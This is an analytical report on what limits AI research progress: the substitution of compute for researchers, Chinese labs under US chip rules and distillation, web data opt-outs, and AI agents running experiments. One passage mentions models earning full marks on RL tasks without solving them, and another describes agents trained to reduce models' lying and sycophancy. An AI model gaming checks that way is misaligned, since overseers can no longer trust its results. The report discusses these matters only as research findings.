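In this equation, w is the average wage and r is the price of compute. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a laboratory will increase its compute per employee by σ%. Whitfill and Wu also allowed for permanent differences between the laboratories.

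The basic estimate of the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which means researchers and compute are strong substitutes. As compute became much cheaper relative to staff, the laboratories increased their compute per employee by more than enough to offset the fall in price.

Whitfill and Wu then redefined K from raw compute to the number of experiments near the size of a frontier model that a laboratory could run with its compute. They did this because frontier models had grown enormously over the decade, so an experiment of a useful size might need ever more compute. The new equation also accounts for the compute used to train the laboratory's models. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that additional researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

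The two results differ because each operation became cheaper, but frontier models grew so fast that an experiment near their size became more expensive, even relative to wages. If researchers could easily replace such experiments, the laboratories should have shifted their spending towards staff, but they spent a growing share on compute.

It is hard to say which version is right. Whitfill and Wu have better data for the first, but accounting for model size completely changed the answer, which should not have happened if raw compute were all that mattered. The history of AI methods is also mixed, since small experiments revealed Muon's advantage but led OpenAI's researchers to the wrong conclusion about the best size for a model.

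The data are weak for both versions. There are only 27 observations, each covering one laboratory in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The exact fraction doesn't matter if it stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. This is a serious problem for the second version, because a constant fraction implies that the number of large experiments never changed, and that number is one of the two quantities the test compares. The staff numbers include people who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites.

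Whitfill and Wu checked how much their results depended on their choices. Using only the years from 2020 lowered the first estimate to 1.49, with a large margin of error. Calculating the price of compute differently lowered it to 0.89. That is below 1, which makes researchers and compute mild complements instead of substitutes, though Whitfill and Wu call the result "qualitatively similar". With 0.89 in the formula above, ten times the researchers would do 2.9 times as much research, instead of 4.6 times. The second version's estimate stayed close to zero or below it in every check.

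Whitfill and Wu later co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which calls their earlier results inconclusive. It suggests that laboratories could settle the matter with an experiment that gives teams random amounts of staff and compute. This would be expensive, so the paper also suggests using AI agents in place of some of the staff. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice both.

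The effect of a small change can be estimated without knowing σ. Cunningham and colleagues explain that if a laboratory spends its money efficiently, a 1% increase in one input raises its research output by 1% multiplied by that input's share of total spending. They cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing some well-known models. At that share, 10% more researchers would produce about 3% more research. This assumes that the new researchers are as good as those laboratories already hire. It also depends on managers' beliefs about the value of staff and compute, which could be wrong. The rule fails for large increases, where σ matters a lot.

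### Researchers who can do only part of the work

All of these calculations treat researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that if that were true, enough first-year computing students would together be better at AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Hiring more students won't help if none of them can think of a promising new kind of model.

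Tadepalli's model therefore divides AI research into tasks. In the model, AI systems do some of the tasks and people do the rest, but the same reasoning applies to human beginners. If an unlimited supply of helpers can do a share α of the tasks, the experts can spend all their time on the remaining tasks, and total research rises to at most (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ)) times what the experts could do alone. Here σ measures how easily one task can replace another, not how easily people can replace experimental compute.

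Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61, taken from an economic model of automation because nobody has measured it for AI research. If the helpers could do half the tasks, research would grow at most about sixfold, however many helpers there were. If they could do 90%, the limit would be about 370-fold. With a σ of zero, the two limits would be only twofold and tenfold. Widespread access to computing therefore achieves much more if it lets people learn the difficult parts of research than if it only adds people who can do the easy parts.

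Adding researchers also helps less if they duplicate one another's work. Tadepalli's model includes a penalty for this, so doubling research effort less than doubles the rate of progress. The penalty could be especially large for people who work alone at home and don't know what others have tried, although public competitions such as Jordan's reduce it by publishing every record.

Economists developed these models mainly to study whether AI research could speed itself up once AI systems do much of the work. Tadepalli concludes that this would require AI systems to improve fast enough in two ways. They must take over a growing share of tasks, and they must get more work out of the same chips. The first looks fast enough, but the second is close to the minimum. On Tadepalli's central figures, each doubling of research effort makes AI systems about 2.1 times as efficient, and progress keeps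 accelerating only if that figure is at least 2. Progress accelerated in 49% of 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, though Tadepalli warns against treating this as a probability. The model also leaves out experimental compute, so it excludes the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure.

Cunningham and colleagues include that bottleneck, along with shortages of human labour and data. They estimate that AI progress would become self-sustaining if a one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of how capable models are, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the current effect is 9% and that it has been rising. Much of the evidence for the 9% figure is engineers' reports of their own productivity.

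A laboratory that can run AI researchers on its chips no longer has to choose between hiring people and buying machines, because the machines can also do the research. The companies with the most compute would then also have the most researchers, and newcomers with small computers would compete with AI systems for the tasks that beginners can do.

### Chinese laboratories under US chip limits

China is the nearest thing to a real-world test, because US rules have limited how much compute its laboratories can get but not how many researchers they can hire. The United States has gradually tightened its controls on advanced chips since October 2022, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the latest rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese companies have nevertheless produced leading open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V3, which was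 unusually cheap to train. This suggests that extra compute is not the only thing that matters.

But the limits had gaps, so Chinese researchers were not really working with small computers. Chinese companies could legally rent Nvidia's chips in other countries. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a US agency was trying to find out how common this was, after Moonshot's model Kimi K3 drew attention to it. Chinese developers also used distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. This gave them some of the benefit of the compute that American companies had used to build the stronger models.

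Both gaps are now narrowing. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will offer Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million points of "total processing performance", a measure of the chips' combined speed. That is roughly 760 H100s, enough to repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run in about five months. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so a company can't avoid the rule by spreading its chips across several buildings. Data centres that already exceeded the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

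At least two Chinese laboratories expect to slow down, according to unnamed people familiar with the companies. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects to take a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, The Business Times reports in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November but has not yet done so, partly because American companies have become better at preventing distillation. The new rule could delay the model until 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* also describes laboratories under pressure from both reduced access to compute and tighter limits on distillation.

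If Moonshot is right, compute matters a great deal to a laboratory that already has skilled researchers. But a longer wait between models is weak evidence about σ, because training a given model takes twice as long on half as many chips even if the researchers come up with new methods as quickly as before. Moonshot's forecast also doesn't include the share of its compute that is overseas, so we can't compare the size of the loss with the size of the delay. And Z.AI's delay has at least two causes, only one of which is a shortage of chips.

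Z.AI's other new model suggests that better design can make up for some of the missing compute. On 23 November the company released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The Business Times reports that, according to Z.AI, a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion. We would expect this if a shortage of compute pushes researchers to look for more efficient methods. But Z.AI started with a very large model, which someone working at home does not have.

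The new rule will be a better test of the value of large machines than of widespread access, because its threshold is far above what most researchers use. A Chinese student can still rent the four GPUs that are typical in universities. The rule may do more to restrict ordinary researchers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, since exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to those countries unless the buyer is a qualifying American company. Researchers could compare how often large laboratories and smaller groups in China publish useful new methods before and after November 2026. If the large laboratories published them less often while the smaller groups kept the same pace, that would be much stronger evidence that new methods depend on large machines than a delay in releasing models would be.

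## Is data out of reach for outsiders?

Anyone can download enough text to train a small language model. Data for the later stages of training is harder to get, because companies collect it from their own customers or pay specialists to produce it.

### What each stage of training needs

Pre-training takes by far the most data, and most of it comes free from the web. Common Crawl, a non-profit, has been saving web pages since 2008 and lets anyone download its archive. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) reports that filtered versions of this archive made up over 80% of the training text for GPT-3 and Meta's Llama. One open version, FineWeb, had about 15 trillion tokens when Hugging Face released it in 2024, roughly as many as Meta used for Llama 3.

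A researcher with typical hardware would run out of compute long before running out of text. Suppose a university team has four H100s for a year and uses about 20 tokens per parameter, following the Chinchilla scaling laws. It could train a model with 20 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, which is less than 3% of FineWeb, a free text dataset. Renting the chips would cost about $96,000 at October 2026 prices.

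The next stage turns a model that continues a text into one that answers questions. Developers train it on human-written answers, worked solutions to problems, and people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Volunteers can produce some of this data. More than 13,000 of them wrote and rated about 160,000 messages for OpenAssistant, an open collection from 2023. The leading companies buy much more. Scale AI, once one of their largest suppliers, had revenue of more than $1.4 billion in 2024, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis.

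ddkang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimates that labelling by people cost about 3.1 times as much as the compute for training the finished models. But finished models account for only a small part of the compute bill. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. If other companies were similar, labelling cost them about a third as much as all their research and development compute. Cunningham and colleagues also note that hardly any estimates of laboratories' data spending exist, so these figures are rough.

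Reinforcement learning needs practice tasks that a computer can mark. For example, a model might have to fix a bug so that a program passes its tests, or find the cheapest two-bedroom flat on a copy of a rental website. The model tries each task many times, and training reinforces whatever led to the successful attempts. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter, put the usual price at $200 to $2,000 a task. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, though one interviewee mentioned around $300,000 for a product as complex as the office chat service Slack. Buyers who want exclusive use of a task pay four to five times as much.

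Outsiders can make some of these tasks. A maths task needs only a problem and an answer that a program can check. One founder told Barber and Denain that, for other subjects, knowing the subject and being good at instructing models matter more than machine learning skill. Prime Intellect offers bounties for new tasks, so people with modest computers can also contribute to AI this way. The work is harder than it sounds, because models can get full marks without solving the problem, and they learn nothing from tasks they always pass or always fail.

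Training a model on a reinforcement learning (RL) task can cost more than buying the task. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that a model makes 64 attempts at a task and uses 500,000 tokens on each, at $15 per million tokens. That comes to $480, or $2,400 if the developer uses the task in five training runs. Mechanize builds such tasks and wants companies to pay more for them, but by its figures, a developer who can afford the compute can usually afford the tasks.

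Records of how people use a product are the hardest data to get. They show what customers want and where a model fails them. Barber and Denain mention that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, can turn its users' activity into training tasks. OpenAI and Google each have a chatbot with about a billion users, and an outsider can't collect anything comparable.

### Are websites shutting newcomers out?

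Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask particular crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay away. Few used it against AI companies before 2023. *terms.txt* (2026) summarises an audit of three large training collections, which found that by April 2024 such requests covered more than 5% of the tokens, and more than a quarter of those from the most actively maintained sites. Terms of service restricted the use of 45% of the text in C4, one of the three collections.

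Popular and reliable sites are the most likely to block AI crawlers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked which sites fully blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for training data, in August and September 2025.

| Websites | Share blocking GPTBot |
|---|---|
| One million most visited | 10.6% |
| Thousand most visited | 25.2% |
| News outlets | 34.2% |
| News outlets with high factual accuracy | 55.4% |
| News outlets with low factual accuracy | 3.7% |

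Few ordinary websites opt out of AI training. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, examined 3.4 million sites in five countries in October 2026 and found that the share opting out ranged from 0.7% in Germany to 3.8% in the Czech Republic. These figures are somewhat low because Lawenda took the addresses from Common Crawl, which leaves out sites that block it. In a random sample of Slovak addresses, 4.3% opted out. Most of the Czech opt-outs (78%) came from defaults set by website-building and hosting companies, not from choices by site owners, so many more sites could opt out at once if a few more companies changed their defaults.

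So far, developers who respect these requests lose little. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) took an educational selection from FineWeb and removed every site that had opted out by January 2025, which left 8% fewer tokens. They then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from each version. The average score on ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning was 42.8% without the opted-out sites and 42.5% with them. When they also removed 1,158 news publishers, the average was 42.6%, probably because other sites repeat the news. However, models trained without the publishers that opted out did worse on medical questions. Larger models can remember more rare facts, so they might lose more.

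The much larger Apertus project also did without the opted-out sites, training a Swiss open model with up to 70 billion parameters on a version of FineWeb that excluded them (*Apertus*, 2025). Its developers didn't need secret text, though they did need a public supercomputer.

Old copies of pages that are now blocked to crawlers also remain available. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that over 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 in FineWeb's educational selection came from sites that now block Common Crawl. Newcomers can still download these pages, although the sites' owners may object. New reporting and research will be harder to get.

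Money matters more for such material. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 for training on its articles, then licensed its content to Amazon in May 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The Wall Street Journal, Le Monde and several other newspapers have licensing deals with OpenAI and allow its crawlers while explicitly blocking others. A student is unlikely to get a licensing deal like these.

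### Will public text run out?

A shortage of text would affect the companies with the most compute first. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated the usable stock of public human writing at 300 trillion tokens, adjusted for quality and repeated use, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It gave an 80% chance that language models would be using all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032.

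The date when the text would run out depended on how companies trained their models. If they chose the model size that gave the best accuracy for the training compute, the text would be enough for a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which Villalobos and colleagues expected in 2028. But companies often train a smaller model on more text because it is cheaper to run. Doing this moderately would use up the text by 2027, and doing it to an extreme would use it up by 2025.

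In an earlier version of the forecast, from 2022, high-quality text would run out by 2024, based on a stock of only about 10 trillion tokens. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could work better than books and scientific papers, and that models could learn from the same text several times.

Stanford HAI reports that some leading researchers now say the good public text has been used up. But the largest training sets that companies have disclosed contain tens of trillions of tokens, well below the estimated 300 trillion available. Companies keep most of their recent figures secret, so it is hard to tell how close they are to the limit.

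Training on the same text repeatedly helps only for a while. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites research in which the benefit almost disappeared after about four passes. Better training methods can get more from the same text. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) finds that sparse models, in which many weights are zero, make better use of limited data.

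Another approach is to have AI write extra material. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) compares two models with 8 billion parameters, each limited to 10 billion tokens of original text. One was trained on the text four times, and its scores levelled off. The other was trained on it once, with AI-generated reasoning added to each document, and kept improving, especially in maths. Each model would take about a week to train on eight H100s, so a small research group can study how to cope with scarce data without a frontier company's compute.

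Stanford HAI concludes that synthetic (AI-generated) data still can't fully replace human writing in pre-training. Mixing the two can make training five to ten times faster, but the resulting model is no better than one trained on real text alone. Synthetic data works well in the later stages of training. Reinforcement learning also needs less human writing, since the model produces its own attempts and people supply only the tasks and a way to grade them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies can expand the supply of such data more easily than the supply of web text, partly because AI can help make it.

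### Borrowing data from a stronger model

Developers who lack data can use a stronger model's answers as a cheap substitute, a practice called distillation. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters article carried by AsiaOne, describes the practice based on a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University picked about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them, which gave them 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to further train one of Alibaba's models.

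An individual could afford this. If each answer were 5,000 tokens long, 5,000 answers would cost $375 at Mechanize's price of $15 per million tokens. The obstacle is more often legal, because OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models. Some open-weight models have licences that allow distillation, so an outsider can use one of those as the teacher instead, though it will be some months behind the best models.

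Distillation passes on only selected skills from the stronger model. The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who rely on it too much could be left waiting for other people's breakthroughs. It therefore does more to help followers catch up than to make advanced AI arrive sooner, unless the followers go on to discover something new.

### How much did distillation help China?

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes millions of requests that yielded billions of tokens. According to the agencies, the companies got around regional blocks by using unofficial resellers, and saved money by sharing subscriptions among teams of developers.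 The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of the data.

In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Chen and Li (2026) reported for the state-owned Global Times that China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and said developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation. Reuters also found disagreement about distillation's effect. A US official said Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

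The advisory is better evidence that distillation happened than that distillation explains China's progress. It lists the models that the companies copied from, but doesn't estimate how much worse the Chinese models would have been without distillation. Some of its dates are also puzzling. It lists twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out only in September 2025. Most of the others appeared after DeepSeek had first released both models, so they could have contributed only to later versions.

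The amount of distilled data doesn't show how much distillation helps either. DeepSeek-V3 learned from almost 15 trillion tokens in pre-training, so 10 billion distilled tokens would be less than a thousandth of that. But a small amount of good data can make a large difference late in training. A company could measure the effect by training the same model with and without the distilled answers. Watching whether Chinese models fall behind as American companies get better at blocking distillation would be less informative, because the new limits on renting chips, which took effect in November 2026, could also make them fall behind.

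### Does data hold people back once they have compute?

Individuals with the money and compute to use data can usually get enough of it. Public text is plentiful for training on a few GPUs, and people can write, buy or generate much of the data for later stages. Mechanize argues that data and compute are complements, so spending far too little on either wastes most of the money spent on the other. Someone with four GPUs is nearly always short of compute rather than data.

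People who want to invent methods need to collect even less data. Everyone in Keller Jordan's contest trains on the same portion of FineWeb, so Larry Dial could set records without collecting any.

In some areas, though, data is scarce and money doesn't easily fix that. Some researchers turn down projects for lack of data, and *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists medicine, advanced maths, good code and languages other than English as areas where it is especially scarce. If there is little writing online in a language, a large company has little to download too. Speakers of that language may be better placed than the company to record and write more.

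Usage records are a more serious problem for outsiders, because they come from having customers. They would matter more if progress came mainly from better data rather than better model designs. Cunningham and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. If Millidge is right, a company with a billion users has an advantage, because it can see where its models fail and learn which new data they need, while an outsider has to guess.

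## Is expertise scarcer than computing power?

In 2022 a team at Georgetown University asked American AI researchers what their projects depended on, and most named skilled people rather than computers. The university's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) first published the results in 2023.

### What researchers said they needed

For the survey in *Resource Democratization* (2024), Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues listed 27,172 people at American institutions who had published in any of 20 leading AI journals and conferences, then added 3,894 people with AI jobs in industry. Less than 2% of the people on the list responded, with 410 completing the survey and 123 answering part of it. Of those who completed it, 67% worked at universities and 29% at companies.

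Each respondent chose the project from the past five years that had contributed most to their field. 90% rated "specialized knowledge, talent, or skills" as very or extremely important to its success, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. The wording favours talent, because hardly any researcher would call knowledge unimportant, while plenty of good projects need neither a large amount of compute nor unique data.

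Results were similar on other questions that didn't have this problem. If their budget doubled, 52% of respondents said they would first hire researchers or programmers, about a fifth would first buy compute, and a similar share would first spend the money on data. Respondents had also rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute. Still, 76% had at least sometimes revised a project because they were short of compute.

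The survey also asked what drives progress in AI as a whole. The table shows the share of respondents who strongly agreed that each factor had driven progress in the past decade or would do so in the next.

| Factor | Past decade | Next decade |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | 59% | 40% |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% |
| Greater support for AI projects | 33% | 42% |
| More researchers in the field | 32% | 35% |
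| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% |

Respondents ranked compute first among the factors behind AI progress over the past decade. For the next decade, they ranked having more researchers last, which counts against the argument about cheap computing. They wanted skilled colleagues for their own projects, but few strongly believed that a larger field would make faster progress.

Gelles and Kinoshita found much less worry about compute than they had expected. In an AIhub interview, *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), they suggested this was because academics with little compute had already moved into subfields and projects that don't need much. One respondent described doing this on purpose and said that "there are several lifetimes worth of projects in these areas."

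If they are right, the survey is weak evidence about what limits the field. Researchers who gave up on training large models years ago no longer think of proposing such projects, so they don't reject any for lack of GPUs. Respondents would therefore report few problems with compute whether it hardly mattered or mattered so much that most people had stopped trying. The survey was also unlikely to reach anyone who had left AI research for lack of hardware. The heaviest users of compute were the most worried about getting enough, and Gelles and colleagues suggest that this too could come from people sorting themselves into different kinds of work.

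The survey also sampled only people who had already published AI research or found a technical job in AI, so it is weak evidence about outsiders. It took place in mid-2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. A better test would follow researchers who applied for time on a public supercomputer and compare those who narrowly won it with those who narrowly missed out. If the winners then took up different problems and produced more useful methods, a lack of compute had been holding them back, even if they would have said otherwise in a survey.

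### What the expertise consists of

Part of this expertise is knowing how to keep a large training run going. In 2022 Meta published the logbook of a team that had trained OPT-175B, a model about the size of GPT-3, on 992 GPUs. Machines failed so often that the engineers restarted the run by hand at least 35 times in two months. At other times the model suddenly got much worse at predicting text, and they went back to an earlier saved copy and continued with smaller training steps. They had to judge how far back to go and how much to shrink the steps, and each wrong guess wasted time on all the GPUs.

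By 2024 Meta had turned much of this knowledge into software. Training of the largest Llama 3 model stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours, but engineers had to do significant work by hand only three times. This kind of expertise is scarce partly because large machines are scarce. Someone with a single GPU seldom runs into these problems, so they can't learn to solve them at home.

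Choosing experiments is a different skill, and people can practise it on one GPU. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how much compute this skill saves. They compared 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford with 20 AI models on eight research problems, such as selecting training text. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100. The experts and models only proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI agent wrote the code for everyone.

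Jaffe and Sherburn express the result as a compute multiplier. If the best expert reaches a score after 40 hours and a model reaches it after 20, the model's multiplier is 2. OpenAI's o1, a leading model in 2024, had a multiplier of 0.07. The experts could match its final results with about 7% of the compute, so on these problems their skill had the same effect as using a machine about 14 times as fast.

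The strongest experts began by repeating the same experiment to see how much the score varied, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Experts also typically changed one thing at a time. Older models such as o1 mostly kept adjusting the settings of their first working solution. Anyone can read about the experts' habits in a minute, but a beginner still wouldn't know from them which of a hundred possible experiments to run next.

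People pick up much of this judgement from one another. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold regular sessions where colleagues could get help with experiments that had gone wrong, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* describes a fellowship in AI safety research that places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors at a time. A programme that needs almost one mentor per fellow can't expand the way a free online course can.

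Know-how also moves when people change jobs. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020, and several of them had helped write the GPT-3 paper. They had to raise money for chips, but they already knew how to build a large language model. By 2023 their company was selling a chatbot that competed with OpenAI's.

### Pay, hiring and doctorates

Meta's experience in 2025 suggests that chips alone are not enough. The company had one of the world's largest stocks of AI chips, but its Llama 4 models disappointed many developers that April. Within months it was offering very large pay packages to researchers at rival laboratories and start-ups. The New York Times reported that Meta offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old who had left a doctoral programme, about $250 million over four years. At $30,000 a chip, that would have bought more than 8,000 GPUs.

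Top researchers are this valuable because they work with large machines, so offers like this don't prove that expertise is scarcer than compute. Someone who made all of Anthropic's computing 1% more productive would have been worth about $100 million in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The same improvement to a university project with four rented H100s would save about $18 a week.

At more ordinary rates of pay, whether people or compute cost more depends on where the research happens. Jaffe and Sherburn valued their experts' time at $119 an hour, or $4,760 for a 40-hour week. Renting four H100s for that week cost well under half as much, at $1,840. People are therefore the main cost of a typical university project, unless doctoral students do most of the work for much less. This may be another reason the Georgetown respondents wanted to hire first. Frontier laboratories spend more on compute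 than on salaries, and an unpaid hobbyist's costs are almost entirely hardware.

Some researchers at the leading laboratories have no doctorate. Alec Radford, who led the development of the original GPT, had only a bachelor's degree, and Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, has no degree. Both started when the field was much smaller. More recently, Gabriel Petersson dropped out of school in Sweden, worked as a software engineer at start-ups and then became a researcher on OpenAI's video model, Sora. He says he learned much of the necessary maths and machine learning from ChatGPT.

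Public results, like Keller Jordan's work on Muon, can also take the place of qualifications. But these cases attract attention because they are unusual, and the laboratories don't publish how many of their researchers lack a doctorate.

### Agents that run experiments

If expertise is scarce, AI systems that have some could change who can do research. Andrej Karpathy gave a simple demonstration in March 2026 with autoresearch, a program that lets an AI agent improve the training of a small language model on one GPU. Kahn (2026) explains in *The Karpathy Loop* that the agent had one file to edit, one score to improve and a fixed time limit for each experiment. It kept the changes that helped and built on them.

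Karpathy's autoresearch agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster. Renting one H100 GPU for two days costs about $130, not including the cost of the agent. Karpathy released the code, and the blog post *I Trained a Model Using Karpathy's Autoresearch* describes running about 20 experiments with it on a MacBook Air.

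Some critics told Karpathy that companies had automated this kind of search years ago. He replied that the older systems were far weaker, since an AI agent can write any code, learn from earlier experiments and look things up on the internet. But Karpathy had already supplied a good deal of expertise by writing the training program, choosing the score and giving the agent its instructions. His program was also only 630 lines long, and the training software for a frontier model is vastly larger.

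Agents have since competed directly with experienced researchers. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open-weight models, such as lying under pressure or agreeing with a user's mistakes. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and tried it for about 30 minutes on one H200 GPU. It then shared the score with the others and repeated the process for up to 48 hours. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and a method failed if it made the model noticeably worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

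For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety research worked on seven of these problems, each spending up to eight hours on an idea for one problem. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of them, no human idea scored above zero under the rules.

The contest favored the agents. They tried roughly 150 methods on each problem and learned from every score, while the researchers submitted an idea and never saw how it did. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also overstates how well the agents did. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues therefore do not treat their work as a direct comparison of people and machines. The result does show that many quick attempts by agents can beat one considered attempt by an experienced person. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

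TasteVal was fairer in this respect because the experts could learn from each experiment too. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a compute multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it matched the experts' results with less than half the compute. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. However, the experts were not allowed to use AI to plan experiments or interpret results, as most of them now would.

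Agents already do a lot of research work at OpenAI. By mid-August 2026, they were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person in the research organisation, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), the median has since reached $2,400 a day. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers use as much as $23,000.

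OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Agents also now provide some of the know-how that researchers used to get from colleagues. Fewer researchers attend OpenAI's troubleshooting sessions, and one team has stopped holding them.

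Agents may finish more tasks without speeding up progress by the same amount. OpenAI points out that researchers will spend more of their time on the steps agents can't do, that these steps will become the new bottlenecks, and that compute may become one too. Another reason for caution is that when Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its staff's real work, none met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two that lead its own index of AI capability, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*.

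### Can AI systems choose what to study?

Every problem in TasteVal and in Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues' study came with a score to improve. Researchers also have to decide which problems are worth months of work, usually without such a score.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of judgement on proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers rated them, discussed their disagreements with a partner and rated the proposals again. The test used 92 pairs of proposals in which one had scored clearly higher than the other. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the higher-scoring proposal in 60% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would have picked it in 77%.

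The test used so few pairs that each model's result has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so even the best model may have done little better than chance. Human judgement was also an unreliable standard, since the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before their discussions. Nobody carried out the proposals to check whether the experts were right, so the test shows only whether models share their preferences.

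*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals, which six language models wrote based on papers available in 2025, with papers published in 2026. The models chose the same subjects and general methods as human researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest ratings to the ones that matched no human paper, which suggests that the models weren't finding good ideas that people had missed.

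Models beat the experts at choosing experiments in TasteVal, but their success may depend on quick feedback. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated four of their problems without telling the models how the scoring worked. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although the drop was not statistically significant with so few problems. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the model, because the experts had known the scoring rules.

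The models also did not invent anything fundamentally new. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 of the AI solutions, and it found none with a component missing from earlier research. Most of the better solutions combined known methods. But the experts' solutions contained no such inventions either, so the problems were probably a poor test of invention, because a 40-hour budget on one GPU favors combining existing ideas well.

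### Who gains from AI assistants?

Someone who can code a little, has one GPU and knows nobody in the field stands to gain a lot from AI agents. Larry Dial set records in Jordan's contest without any colleagues in AI, so he lacked the help that researchers at OpenAI got at their troubleshooting sessions. An agent can now provide much of that help. Many people in rich countries could also afford the work that Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues' agents did. Trying 150 methods for half an hour each takes 75 GPU-hours, or about $205 at the H100's rental price, and five agents working for 48 hours cost $960. The total is roughly $1,200 per problem, not including the cost of testing the methods.

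But if expertise is sold by the hour, the people who can buy the most hours gain the most. The median OpenAI researcher uses $2,400 worth of AI models a day. That would rent 36 H100s for the day, nine times as many GPUs as a typical university researcher has for all their work. $2,400 is also at least twice the average yearly income in a low-income country. OpenAI doesn't pay these prices for its own models, so an outsider would have to spend more than OpenAI does to keep up.

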